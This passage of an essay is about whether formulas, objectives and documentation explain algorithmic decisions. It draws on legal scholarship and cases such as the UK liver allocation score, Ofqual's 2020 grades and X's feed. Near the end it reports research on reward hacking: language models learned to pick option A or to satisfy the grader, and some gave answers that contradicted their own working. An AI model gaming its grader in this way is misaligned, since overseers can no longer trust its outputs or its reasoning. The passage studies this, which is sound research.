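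Vredenburgh concedes part of this, accepting that an explanation is no use to someone who cannot appeal, and that an institution should sometimes make a good less scarce instead of advising people how to compete for it. Seth Lazar defends explanation on different grounds in MINT's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*. He argues that the public must be able to know how those who govern it use their power, and to challenge how they use it, so an office that quietly corrected every mistake would not be enough.

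### Is the formula useless or only unreadable?

The Court of Justice in Luxembourg rejected a complex formula as an explanation because people like CK could not be expected to understand it. It did not call the formula irrelevant, and it required companies to show material they say is secret to a judge or regulator. The Vienna expert had good reason to want the formula, because CK had already received an account that did not match the decision to refuse her. An easily understood explanation can be false, so someone with access to the calculation has to be able to check it.

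The Council of State required the authority to disclose the technical details and to provide a translation for judges, who are professionals but usually cannot read code. Vredenburgh's free experts could read the code for everyone else, but they could not find in it the reasons for adopting the rule, which she thinks people need to challenge it.

None of these authorities rejects formal knowledge, but none accepts it alone as the explanation owed to an affected person. A bank may still be able to produce a usable account from formal knowledge without understanding its own model. Staff can check a proposed counterfactual by running the forest once, even where finding the smallest sufficient change would be too hard. They need the trained model for this, because neither the objective function nor the training procedure gives a score for anyone.

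## The view that a rule must be justified as well as described

An applicant can understand exactly why a bank refused a loan and still think the bank's rule is bad. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) argue that most proposals for explaining algorithms are incomplete because they cover what a rule is but not why anyone should accept it. Selbst and Barocas want developers to record and defend the choices behind a system.

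### A rule that anyone can read

Suppose a tax authority trains a model on its past audits and gets a single rule: audit everyone whose surname has R as its third letter. Suppose also that those audits found fraud by 6 per cent of the taxpayers with such names and 2 per cent of the others. The rule is easy to apply, but nobody can say what the letter has to do with fraud.

The surname rule is nonintuitive, whereas the bank's forest of 500 trees is inscrutable. Selbst and Barocas think that people who call for explanations often confuse these two problems, which need different remedies. The remedy for inscrutability is a description people can understand, so builders can choose a simpler model or find a simpler way to describe the complex one. Neither would help with the surname rule, which is already simple. People who object to it want to know why the letter predicts fraud.

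Selbst and Barocas call a result "nonintuitive" when people have no way to reason about it from what they already know. They avoid the more common words "unintuitive", which they take to describe a result that is surprising until someone explains it, and "counterintuitive", which they take to describe the opposite of what people expect.

Such rules are not new. Selbst and Barocas cite an American credit-scoring system from the 1970s that gave applicants 39 points if they had lived at their address for less than six months, 30 points for six to 17 months, and 27 for 18 to 41 months. Applicants had to stay for seven and a half years to get back to 39 points. Selbst and Barocas use the system to illustrate complexity, but each line is easy to read. It is hard to see why someone who moved in last month should be a better risk than someone who moved in two years ago.

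### Why a plausible story is not enough

People usually judge a rule by asking whether it makes sense to them, and this sometimes works very well. Rich Caruana and colleagues studied a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, and found that it assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. Anyone who knows a little about asthma could see that something was wrong. Patients with asthma had gone to hospital sooner and received faster, more intensive treatment, so fewer of them had died. A hospital that relied on the model might have stopped giving them that treatment.

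Selbst and Barocas ask what would have happened if the model had linked lower risk to skin cancer instead. Doctors would have had no explanation for the link, and so no good basis for accepting or rejecting it. Machine learning is valuable largely because it finds patterns that people would miss, but those are the patterns that intuition is least helpful in judging.

People are also too good at inventing stories to explain patterns. Selbst and Barocas remembered an experiment in which a model told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background of photographs, but they disagreed about which animal had been in the snow until they looked it up. Either version would have sounded convincing. In another of their examples, employees who had installed a web browser that did not come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. An executive at the company that found this suggested that such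 people were informed consumers who made active choices. That may be right, but people could invent an equally good story for a coincidence.

The surname rule could be due to chance, since someone who tries every letter in every position will find a few that seem to predict fraud. Validation on new audits would probably expose this. The rule could also be due to uneven auditing, which validation would not expose. Suppose 6 per cent of all taxpayers cheat, whatever their name, and ordinary audits catch a third of the cheats. If auditors had investigated people with these surnames thoroughly enough to catch every cheat, the recorded fraud rates would be 6 per cent for them and 2 per cent for everyone else. New audits carried out in the same way would reproduce the pattern.

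Alternatively, a dishonest tax adviser might serve a community where such surnames are common. The pattern would then be real, but the authority would audit many honest members of that community when it could have audited the adviser's clients.

The rule would be the same whether the cause was uneven auditing or the dishonest adviser, and the measured error rate could be too. To tell these cases apart, someone has to find out where the records came from and what else the developers tried. This is the best argument for documentation, because even a full description of the rule would not supply that information.

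### What developers would have to write down

Selbst and Barocas want the documentation to cover the values and constraints that shaped the project, how these affected the model, and how people use its output.

A bank, for example, might want to avoid defaults, maximise profit or find good borrowers whom other lenders overlook. If it wants profit, it might train its model to predict the expected profit from each applicant instead of the risk of default. If it wants overlooked borrowers, it might still predict default but pay for new kinds of data about them. The documentation would record the bank's goal and its limits on money, staff and data. It would also list the training data, input facts and learning method the developers chose, the options they rejected, and their reasons.

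How lenders use the output matters because they can act on the same forecast in different ways. One lender might automatically refuse anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 50 per cent, while a local credit union asks a loan officer to review everyone between 40 and 60 per cent. An applicant at 55 per cent would be refused by the first lender but reviewed by the credit union. A predatory lender could use the same forecast to find people in neglected areas who would accept a higher interest rate than their risk justifies, and people can see what is wrong with that without examining the model.

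Selbst and Barocas suggest two ways to give outsiders access. Developers could publish an impact statement, like those that American environmental law has required since 1970, and invite comments before finishing it. It would cover the likely effects of the chosen system, the alternatives and doing nothing. Companies may not want to publish their strategy, so the law could instead let them keep the documents private until a regulator or court needs them.

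European law already requires some of this justification. Article 35 of the GDPR requires organisations to carry out an impact assessment for high-risk uses of personal data. They may keep the assessment private, but must consult the data protection authority if it indicates a high risk. Annex IV of the AI Act will require a design rationale, which is also close to what proponents of this view want.

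Their main example is an imagined lawsuit. A lender uses social media data that predicts default for no obvious reason, and journalists discover that its system disadvantages black applicants. Some of these applicants sue for discrimination. Their lawyer asks the lender's engineer what social media has to do with creditworthiness, and the engineer can only answer that "the data says so". Some legal scholars, including Pauline Kim, think the lender should lose at this point because nobody can explain the link.

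Selbst and Barocas would let the engineer explain why the team used the data. The team's records might show that black applicants' approval rate was 12 percentage points lower than white applicants' without the social media data and 7 points lower with it (again, invented figures). In that case, a court that banned the data for being strange would preserve the larger gap. Selbst and Barocas do not think every documented reason should succeed, however. If the team used the data because more intuitive measures were too expensive, they would expect courts to decide case by case.

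One weakness is that developers write these records themselves. An engineer who can invent a story to explain a strange correlation can also write a flattering account of the project. This is harder if the opposing party can see the test results and question the engineer under oath.

It is less clear what should happen if the documentation is honest but uninformative. The tax authority's developers might have written only that they tried many variables and that the surname letter improved accuracy. Selbst and Barocas accept that some models will remain hard to judge even with documentation. A court assessing such a model would have little evidence except error rates, which the defenders of formal knowledge already offer.

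### What officials lose when they cannot read their own rule

Strandburg, in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (2019), points out that others besides the people affected by a decision need explanations. In a large system, a legislature or the public sets the goals, rulemakers turn these into criteria, and other officials apply the criteria to individual cases. These groups need explanations from one another long before anyone writes to an applicant.

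Having to write out the reasons for a rule helps officials notice gaps and inconsistencies. Courts and the public can use those reasons to check whether the officials are pursuing the goals they were given, and specialists can use them to coordinate their work. Giving reasons also treats citizens as people who can think about the rules that govern them.

Strandburg therefore rejects the common reply that human decision-makers are black boxes too. The law requires officials to give reasons because nobody can see into their minds and they are prone to bias and error.

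She thinks that much of this is still possible with an inscrutable model. Officials can still explain which criteria they have automated, which facts the model uses and how staff should combine its output with other evidence. They can also explain what the model predicts. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial wants to know the risk of a serious crime, but the available data may record arrests for any crime. People can object to that substitution without understanding anything else about the model.

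Officials lose the chance to read the rule and imagine cases in which it would go wrong. In Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia project, the researchers found the problem with asthma only by reading the readable model, although they also had a more accurate neural network. Strandburg notes that the network had presumably learned the same mistake, and that nobody could tell what other dangerous patterns it contained. Testing it on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the mistake, since those with asthma would also have received the extra care.

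The officials who apply the rule have a similar problem. A court can apply a blood-alcohol limit without knowing the reason for it, but a judge needs to know the reason for a sentencing guideline to depart from it sensibly. Likewise, a loan officer told to treat the forest's score as advice may know that the applicant has just been promoted but not whether the score already reflects this.

Outside contractors can make matters worse. They may know a lot about data but little about, say, child welfare, while the officials who hire them may understand the field but not the data. Confidentiality agreements can prevent the two groups from telling each other what they need to know.

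Strandburg proposes that agencies publish everything about the rule that they can explain and invite comments on it, as they do with ordinary rules. The official record would include a summary of the training data and the validation results. Companies could not use trade secrecy to avoid explaining the parts of the rule, although the training data would normally stay confidential to protect privacy. She does not want to ban inscrutable models from rulemaking altogether, partly because, if the duty to explain were that strict, officials and courts might decide that it did not apply to these tools at all.

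### Explaining a score and justifying a refusal

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, applies a similar idea to individual credit decisions. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone reached a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is the set of reasons that support it. People expect a judge to set out the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, not to describe the neurons that fired while thinking about the case.

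Górski thinks technical explanations often give a loan applicant the equivalent of a description of the neurons behind a person's decision. Even with the source code, weights and training data, most applicants would not know what to do next.

He says a justification should include the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and a chain of argument that both the applicant and a supervisor can examine. He compares a bank that buys scores from a credit agency to a court that hears an expert witness. Polish courts rarely depart from expert opinions, but a court cannot justify its judgment merely by saying that an expert has decided the matter.

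Górski bases his legal argument on Article 18(8) of the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which gives consumers a right to a clear and comprehensible explanation of a credit assessment that involves automated processing, even if a person makes the final decision. He also relies on European guidelines on automated decisions, under which an organisation should say why it considers the categories of data it uses pertinent. A lender that used a letter of the applicant's surname would struggle to explain why it was pertinent. The directive also requires lenders to base the assessment on relevant information about a consumer's financial and economic circumstances, and a surname is not a financial circumstance.

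His approach could make a difference to the applicant whom the forest scored at 53. Suppose the bank's written policy is to refuse anyone whose debts exceed a third of their income. The applicant, with debts of 10 and an income of 40, is within that limit. The policy does not justify the refusal, so the bank would have to defend its reliance on the score or grant the loan.

If the applicant had owed 15, though, the bank could have cited its policy without mentioning the forest, even if its staff had looked only at the score. The policy would have been a good reason for the decision, but not the actual one. This matters less with judges, because a higher court can check whether their stated reasons support the result. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, however, the Court of Justice required companies to describe the procedure and principles they actually applied. A bank therefore needs to describe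 its decision accurately as well as justify it, and an accurate description may require technical explanation. Górski accepts that technical explanations are useful to developers.

The documents that Selbst and Barocas want would justify the bank's rule to a court or regulator, whereas Górski wants the bank to justify to the applicant its decision to refuse them. A bank could have excellent reasons for adopting the forest but no good reason to refuse this applicant.

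### How much the defenders of formal knowledge accept

Coglianese and Lehr think an agency can rely on a factor that has no intuitive link to the outcome. In a footnote replying to Selbst and Barocas, they add that the agency need not show a causal link either. They also borrow Selbst and Barocas's point that causes can be just as complicated as correlations, so a rule based on causes might be no easier to understand.

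This is probably a fair account of American administrative law, though a court can set aside a decision that is too implausible to be the product of expertise. A judge might well think that of the surname rule, at least until the tax authority produced good test results. But the reply does not answer Selbst and Barocas's main argument. They do not think the law should insist on intuitive rules either, and they criticise scholars who do. They also wrote about private companies and deliberately left out government. An agency could be free to use a strange factor and still have to explain why it chose its data and rejected the alternatives.

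The two sides agree that the choice of objective should be explained and defended. Coglianese and Lehr say that an agency must "reveal and justify" its choice of outcome variable and objective function, and Selbst and Barocas want developers to record and defend the same choices. For the surname rule, such a defence could be enough to expose uneven auditing. The authority would have to admit that its model predicts recorded fraud, and critics could then ask how the auditors had decided whom to investigate thoroughly.

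It would be much less likely to expose the dishonest adviser. Recorded fraud might be a good outcome variable in that case, and the error rate might be low. The problem would be that the authority had overlooked a better rule. In the beluga whale case, the court accepted the agency's model partly because nobody had proposed a better one. Taxpayers could hardly propose a better rule without knowing that the authority was using their surnames, and Coglianese and Lehr expect agencies to be able to keep secret how they choose whom to inspect. Under Selbst and Barocas's approach, the developers would have to record which alternatives they had considered, and a court could ask why they had not looked for whatever the letter stood for.

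Coglianese and Lehr welcome complexity in a model because it makes forecasts more accurate. Strandburg accepts that the accuracy may sometimes be worth having, but she considers it a drawback in every case that officials cannot understand their own rule. She would leave the final decision to those who set the system's goals, including the public where appropriate. She also warns officials that citizens may find some uses of an inscrutable model unacceptable, however well it performs in tests.

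## Whether a published formula shows how a system will behave

Officials who can read a rule do not always notice where it goes wrong. The UK's liver allocation score is a fairly ordinary statistical formula whose purpose was public from the start, yet it put two groups of patients at a disadvantage for years. Strandburg still has a point when she worries that officials who cannot read their own rule cannot imagine how it will fail.

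### A score for every patient and every liver

NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the public body that runs organ donation in the UK, introduced the Transplant Benefit Score in March 2018. It applies to most livers from donors declared brain-dead. When one becomes available, a computer calculates the score for each eligible patient in the country, and NHSBT offers the liver to whoever scores highest. According to NHSBT's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the calculation uses 16 facts about the patient, such as age, blood tests and tumour size, and six about the donor and the match.

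The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three goals that the service considered. It could have put the sickest patients first (need), or those likely to live longest with a new liver (utility). It chose benefit, which combines the two:

score = expected days alive with this liver − expected days alive without a transplant

Both halves count only the next five years. Each comes from a survival model, a standard tool in medical statistics:

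S(t) = S₀(t) raised to the power exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

S(t) is the patient's chance of being alive at time t, and S₀(t) is the same chance for a reference patient. The x's are the facts about the case, and the b's are weights estimated from past patients. If the reference patient has an 80 per cent chance of surviving a year and another patient's exponential term is 2, that patient's chance is 0.8², or 64 per cent. Adding up the chances for every day over five years gives the expected days alive, which cannot exceed 1,826.

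### Why five years matters

Suppose doctors knew exactly how long two patients would live. The figures are invented.

| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Years alive without a transplant | 3 | 1 |
| Years alive with one | 35 | 15 |
| Full gain | 32 | 14 |
| Gain within five years | 2 | 4 |

The younger patient gains more than twice as much from the liver but gets half the score, because nothing after the fifth year counts.

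Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the developers chose a five-year cap because they lacked longer records. In 2015, three years before the launch, a patient group warned through official channels that the cap would underestimate what younger patients stood to gain. The group could see this from the objective without knowing the weights, which gives some support to Coglianese and Lehr's view that the objective is the main thing to disclose.

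A published objective shows how a system will behave only if it is the one the system actually optimises. NHSBT's public page, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, states that the scheme should increase the number of life-years gained from transplanted livers. Anyone who read only that statement would expect the scheme to favour younger patients. Narayanan and his co-authors say that official publicity most emphasised the list of inputs, but they think the quantity a model predicts is often more important for fairness.

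The objective did not reveal how large the effect would be. In 2024, researchers modelled it using the ages and blood tests of 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh, with representative made-up values for the rest. Patients of 60 and over were no sicker than those aged 25 to 49, going by the usual measures of liver disease, but their median score was 1,317 against 706. The median predictions behind those scores were:

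| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Days alive with one | 1,573 | 1,599 |

Almost all the difference is in the first row. The cap removes younger patients' advantage after a transplant, but it does not explain why the model predicts so much less time without one for older patients with similar disease. That depends on the weights, and the researchers warned that biases in the waiting-list data might have made the predictions less accurate. Somebody had to run the model to find out that older patients would score nearly twice as high.

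The second row also shows that, with a cap of five years, nearly every group gets about four and a half years from a transplant, so the utility half of the score hardly distinguishes between patients. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures need, although modelling survival after transplant was supposed to be the main reason for adopting it. They found signs of this in simulations from before the launch, but apparently nobody reported it until about a decade after the score was developed, in correspondence about a paper.

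The score put younger patients at a serious disadvantage but did not exclude them. Before 2018, patients aged 26 to 39 waited about 40 days longer for a liver than those over 60. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits*, which relies on BBC reporting, later put the average extra wait for younger people at 156 days. A liver specialist told the Financial Times in 2023 that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. NHSBT disputed claims of this kind, noting that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years.

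### Cancer as an advantage

The second fault was harder to foresee. Other things being equal, the score predicted that patients with liver cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than patients without it. This made their need look smaller, and in the scheme's first three years they rarely got livers through the score.

This happened because the score used one set of models for patients with cancer and another for everyone else, and the statisticians had fitted the two sets to different groups of people. Suppose the general model gives a patient 400 days without a transplant and the cancer model gives the same patient 900 (invented figures). If both give 1,600 days with a new liver, the patient scores 1,200 without a tumour and 700 with one. Each set of weights may look normal on its own, and the absurdity appears only when someone runs the same patient through both.

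In the pneumonia project, Caruana and colleagues found the problem with asthma by reading a single model. Reading the models helped much less with the UK liver allocation scheme, even though each was a readable type. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023) raised the problem in The Lancet. A published reply, cited in a reader's comment on Narayanan's essay, pointed out that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers. That could explain a difference between two groups of patients, but not why a particular patient's prospects should improve on developing a tumour.

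Any doctor shown the result could have recognised it as wrong, but nobody ran the simple test that would have revealed it, which was to change one entry and compare the scores.

The monitoring that at first missed the fault eventually led to a correction. NHSBT replaced the estimates behind the score on 4 October 2022, four and a half years after the launch and five months before the letter appeared in print. In April 2025 seven patient charities were still asking whether the change had worked.

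### Who had the formula

The statisticians at NHSBT had the whole formula, but NHSBT's allocation policy lists only the inputs, not their weights. Even the number of inputs is uncertain, since Narayanan and his co-authors count 28 and the 2025 policy lists 22. The seven charities complained in a joint statement (PSC Support's *NLOS Review*, 2025) that the weights were unclear, and asked NHSBT to share the calculation and have it peer-reviewed.

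Some outsiders knew enough to reproduce the score, and a team led by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist who also signed the letter to The Lancet, built a web calculator for it. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, found the calculator after the health service had repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand an explanation, and she used it to work out that her age counted against her. Her liver doctors did not know the basics of the score, and she had no way to appeal against it.

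Narayanan and his co-authors take this as proof that the inscrutability of algorithms is a myth, since a patient can learn how a system treats her without seeing inside it. This goes a little far, because the calculator could show Meredith that a different age would change her score, but not whether the cap, the waiting-list data or a mistake was responsible. To challenge the score effectively, she would have needed to know the objective and something about where the data came from. Still, she learned more from testing the formula with the calculator than she would have from a page of weights.

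The computer did not always follow the published formula. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* records that an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes in September 2019 accidentally introduced an untested change into the liver scheme. The change altered how many patients appeared on the liver scheme's lists, so even an expert with a perfect copy of the published method would have predicted the wrong lists until staff removed the change eight days later.

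The scheme's overall results gave little warning that patients with cancer were almost shut out of it. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* reports that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years and survival after transplants did not worsen. The scheme was achieving its stated aims, so anyone validating it on total deaths alone would have passed it.

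### What the transplant service has changed

Apart from the new estimates of 2022, NHSBT made one further correction in May 2023, setting the weight for being a hospital inpatient to zero in the models for patients without cancer. It then commissioned a full review. *NLOS*, a response from the charity PSC Support, describes the draft recommendations of September 2025, which include a simpler score based on need, an appeals process, and a calculator for patients and doctors. Age would no longer count as an unadjusted variable. The charity also complained that changes to the scheme agreed more than five years earlier had still not been made.

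The review was complete by December 2025, when NHSBT's medical director announced that Ian Rowe, another signatory of the Lancet letter, would help lead its implementation (Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*). Ten years had passed since the patient group warned about the five-year limit. The delay is hard to blame on a lack of understanding, because NHSBT knew the limit and had heard the objection, but nothing forced it to measure the effect on each age group and publish an answer. For patients like Meredith, however, the lack of disclosure was a real obstacle.

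### Grades from a school's past results

The formula behind England's 2020 A-level grades was easier to interpret. A-levels are the exams on which British universities base most of their offers. When the pandemic forced the government to cancel them, Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers to predict each pupil's grade and to rank the pupils in each subject. It then calculated how many of each grade a school should receive:

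share of a grade = past share + r × (share expected this year − share expected in past years)

The past share came from the school's results over the previous three years. The two expected shares came from the grades achieved nationally by pupils with similar earlier exam results. r was the proportion of this year's pupils whose earlier results Ofqual could match. The school's pupils filled the available grades in the order their teachers had ranked them.

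A class of 20 might be at a school where nobody had recently received the top grade, A*, and 5 per cent had failed. If this year's pupils had done about as well in earlier exams as their predecessors, the grade shares expected for the two groups would cancel out in the formula. The top-ranked pupil could not get an A* and the one ranked last would fail, unless a final national adjustment moved a grade boundary. The teacher's predictions would make no difference. A reader can work this out from the formula in a minute, without any data.

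Ofqual treated small classes differently because the past results of a few pupils are a poor guide to how the next pupils will do. Where a school had five or fewer pupils in a subject, Ofqual used the teachers' grades, and where it had between five and 15, Ofqual combined those grades with the formula's results. Teachers' grades were higher on average, and private schools have more small classes. The share of entries graded A or A* rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2 points at comprehensives. Predicting this difference required knowing class sizes, which were not part of the formula but which Ofqual certainly had.

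When the results came out on 13 August 2020, about 39 per cent of grades were lower than teachers had predicted. Ofqual published a technical report of more than 300 pages the same day. Ofqual had tested several versions of the model on how well they reproduced the 2019 grades. Teachers had not ranked pupils in 2019, so Ofqual ranked them by their actual exam marks, which gave the test more accurate rankings than the model would have in 2020.

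Ofqual, the regulator, had foreseen much of what went wrong. Its officials later told MPs that they had warned the government about exceptional pupils at schools with weak past results. They expected appeals to deal with such cases, but they had not foreseen how people would react. After four days of protests, Ofqual abandoned the calculated grades wherever the teacher's grade was higher. Its chair, Roger Taylor, told MPs that the basic mistake had been to believe the public would ever accept the scheme.

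People could understand this formula without better intuition, and more testing would probably have made it only slightly more accurate. Publishing it earlier might have helped a good deal. In July, the House of Commons Education Committee had asked Ofqual to publish the model before results day, which would have given teachers a month to work through cases like the one above. They would have raised the same objection that pupils raised in August, that a person's grade should not depend on how strangers at the same school had done. This is an objection to the rule itself, of the kind Selbst and Barocas have in mind, and Ofqual could not have answered it by explaining the arithmetic more clearly.

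### The weights behind a social media feed

X, the social network formerly called Twitter, uses a feed algorithm whose basic formula is as simple as Ofqual's. In March 2023 the company published much of its code, and shortly afterwards the weights that it used to rank posts. A neural network estimates how likely a user is to respond to a post in each of several ways. The score is the sum of those probabilities, each multiplied by a weight:

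score = Σ weight × probability of the action

| Predicted action | Weight in April 2023 |
|---|---|
| User likes the post | 0.5 |
| User reposts it | 1 |
| User replies | 13.5 |
| User replies and the author responds to the reply | 75 |
| User asks to see less of this, or blocks or mutes the author | −74 |
| User reports the post | −369 |

The formula gives a like a weight of 0.5 and a reply a weight of 13.5, so one reply counts as much as 27 likes. If a user has a 20 per cent chance of liking a holiday photograph and a 1 per cent chance of replying to it, the photograph scores 0.1 + 0.135 = 0.235, counting only those two actions. A provocative remark with a 5 per cent chance of a like and a 4 per cent chance of a reply scores 0.025 + 0.54 = 0.565, and ranks higher. These weights are more informative than the description of main criteria that the Digital Services Act requires, and an expert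 could reasonably have guessed from them that the feed would favour arguments.

Outsiders could only have guessed how the system would behave. The release did not include the trained network, which had about 48 million parameters, or its training data, so they could not calculate the probabilities for any real post. They could not tell whether the posts that attract replies are mostly quarrels or mostly questions, or how often the large penalty for reports would cancel out the reward for replies.

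In January 2026 X's parent company, xAI, published the code of a new version. It drops the old version's hand-written features and uses a larger network, related to the company's Grok chatbot, to learn what users want from their past behaviour. The final score is still a weighted sum of predicted actions. Unlike the first release, this one left out the objective's numerical weights, so readers could see which actions counted for or against a post but not how much.

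Researchers learned more about the feed's effects by experimenting on it. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for several hundred users in February 2023 with the latest posts from the accounts they followed. Among political posts, 62 per cent of those the algorithm chose expressed anger, against 52 per cent of the latest posts. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm chose. These results fit what one would guess from the weights, but the team collected its data before the company had published any code.

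*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports another result that would have been very hard to guess. Its experiment randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm became more conservative on some current issues, but those who switched the other way did not become less conservative. The likely reason is that the algorithm had led them to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing in the chronological feed.

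None of the published weights refers to politics. The algorithm's effect came from what users posted, what other users responded to and whom they then decided to follow. Fuller disclosure would have helped, because researchers with the trained network could have tested it on posts they chose. But they would still have had to study people using the feed for several weeks to learn that turning the algorithm off does not undo its effect.

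## Whether the training objective shows what a neural network has learned

Even if X had released the neural network behind its feed, outsiders could not have worked out what rule it follows by reading its 48 million parameters. People who build neural networks usually cannot do this for their own models either, even though they know the objective function, the training code and every weight. As Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

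### How a language model acquires its rule

A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, takes in some text and gives every possible next word a probability. Its builders first train it on a very large amount of existing text. The objective is to make this quantity as small as possible on average:

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the word that actually came next)

Suppose the text is "The doctor sent the bill to the" and the next word is "lawyer". A model that gives "lawyer" a probability of 0.2 has a loss of 1.61, and one that gives it 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. The training program works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase or decrease would reduce the loss, and changes the weight slightly in that direction. It then repeats this with more text. Nobody programs in grammar or facts about doctors. If these would help to predict the next word, training may store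 them in the weights, but the objective does not determine where or in what form.

Developers then often train the model with rewards. The model writes several answers to a question, a grader (usually another program) scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A grader that checks only the final answer gives every right answer the same score, whatever method produced it.

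Suppose the questions are multiple-choice, and the correct answer during training always happens to be option A. At least three rules would then get full marks:

| Learned rule | In training, where the answer is always A | New question whose answer is C | New question whose answer is C, but the grader's key says B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | A | C | C |
| Choose A | A | A | A |
| Choose what the grader will accept | A | C | B |

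The objective is the same in all three rows. The rules produce different answers only on new questions. The last column assumes that the model can detect what the grader wants.

### Equal marks, different behaviour

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran the first part of this experiment in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school maths problems into 1,266 multiple-choice questions and used rewards to train language models on them. The options were shuffled for some models, while for others the correct answer was always A. Every reward was accurate in both groups. They then tested all the models on 135 new questions with shuffled options.

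Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with about 1.5 billion weights, got 67 per cent of the problems right after the shuffled training. After the biased training it got 26 per cent right, about the same as guessing, and chose A 99 per cent of the time. It also chose A on most questions about biology, management and other subjects that were not in the training. But some larger Qwen models still solved the problems after the same biased training.

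Some of the models that chose A could still do the maths. An AI judge judged that in about 66 per cent of one model's answers, the written working supported the right answer but the model picked a wrong option, usually A. A stricter check, which looked only at the final number in the working, found this in 19 per cent.

Anyone who had seen the training questions would have noticed that the answer was always A, so the experiment partly supports disclosing the data along with the objective. But they could not have told from the data which models would take the shortcut, since the larger Qwen models learned from the same questions.

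In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of Google's language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies had the same data, objective and code, and differed only in the random starting weights of a small final component and in the order of the examples. On the standard test, all 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent.

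The researchers then tested the copies on pairs of sentences with the subject and object swapped. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". The copies scored anywhere from 0 to 66 per cent on these pairs, where guessing would give 50. The worst ones apparently treated the second sentence as true whenever all its words appeared in the first, a shortcut that had worked well enough in training.

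Breiman had already found that one method could produce 32 different networks of about equal accuracy. The result from McCoy and colleagues is more troubling for an agency that wants to rely on an objective and an error rate, because the agency could have published nearly identical figures for all 100 copies. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls this problem "underspecification" and also reports it in medical imaging and clinical risk prediction. A test report therefore describes only one trained model. If a bank retrains its network with the same code and objective, the old report may not apply to the new network.

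### Whether the recipe is all that anyone can understand

Perhaps nobody can do much better than formal knowledge of a neural network. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that people understand these systems best through their objective, architecture and learning rule. They urged neuroscientists to study how the brain learns instead of trying to decode what it has learned, but their argument also applies directly to legal demands for explanation.

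Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a neural network that learns to recognise objects in photographs. Students learn what those lines do and can adapt them to other problems. After training, the network consists of millions of weights. Researchers can inspect each one, but they cannot say how the network tells a cat from a dog.

Lillicrap and Kording think people can understand something only if it has a compact description. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a comparable set of rules for Go. Any short list would leave out many important rules, which is why books on Go have never captured how an expert plays.

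They expect a network that deals with the everyday world to be at least as hard to compress. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that there is a red one in a famous song. Nobody could work out one of these facts from the others, so a description that included them all would have to be long. Researchers who tried to shrink networks that classify photographs could not readily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and a network of that size is still unreadable.

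If this is right, nobody can meet a law that demands more than formal knowledge of a neural network, and legislators must either accept formal knowledge or forbid such networks. Lillicrap and Kording also make a good case that formal knowledge is informative. An engineer who has the recipe can build a variant and predict some of the effects of changing the recipe. Someone who had only the trained weights, and did not know how they were produced, could do little except run the network on the task it already performs.

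However, most legal questions can be answered without a compact description that works as well as the network itself. For example, the two-word description "Choose A" correctly predicts 99 per cent of the answers that a network with 1.5 billion weights gave on the maths test. The network presumably still contained whatever it had learned about balloons, but that made no difference. Likewise, a court that wants to know whether a lender's network penalises a certain district needs only one true statement about the network. The training recipe would not provide that statement, because the same recipe produced both models that took the shortcut and models that did not.

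Lillicrap and Kording accept that researchers may one day understand trained networks. They point out that an artificial network is much easier to study than a brain, because researchers have all the information about it and can run any experiment they like.

### A network that adds by turning round a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, recovered the rule that a small network had learned. The task was modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 = 2, because eight hours after six o'clock is two o'clock. The network learned the same arithmetic for a clock with 113 hours. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

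A neural network trained to add pairs of numbers soon got every training pair right but did badly on other pairs, because it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the other pairs right too. Nobody could have told from its results on the training pairs alone whether it had memorised the answers or learned to add.

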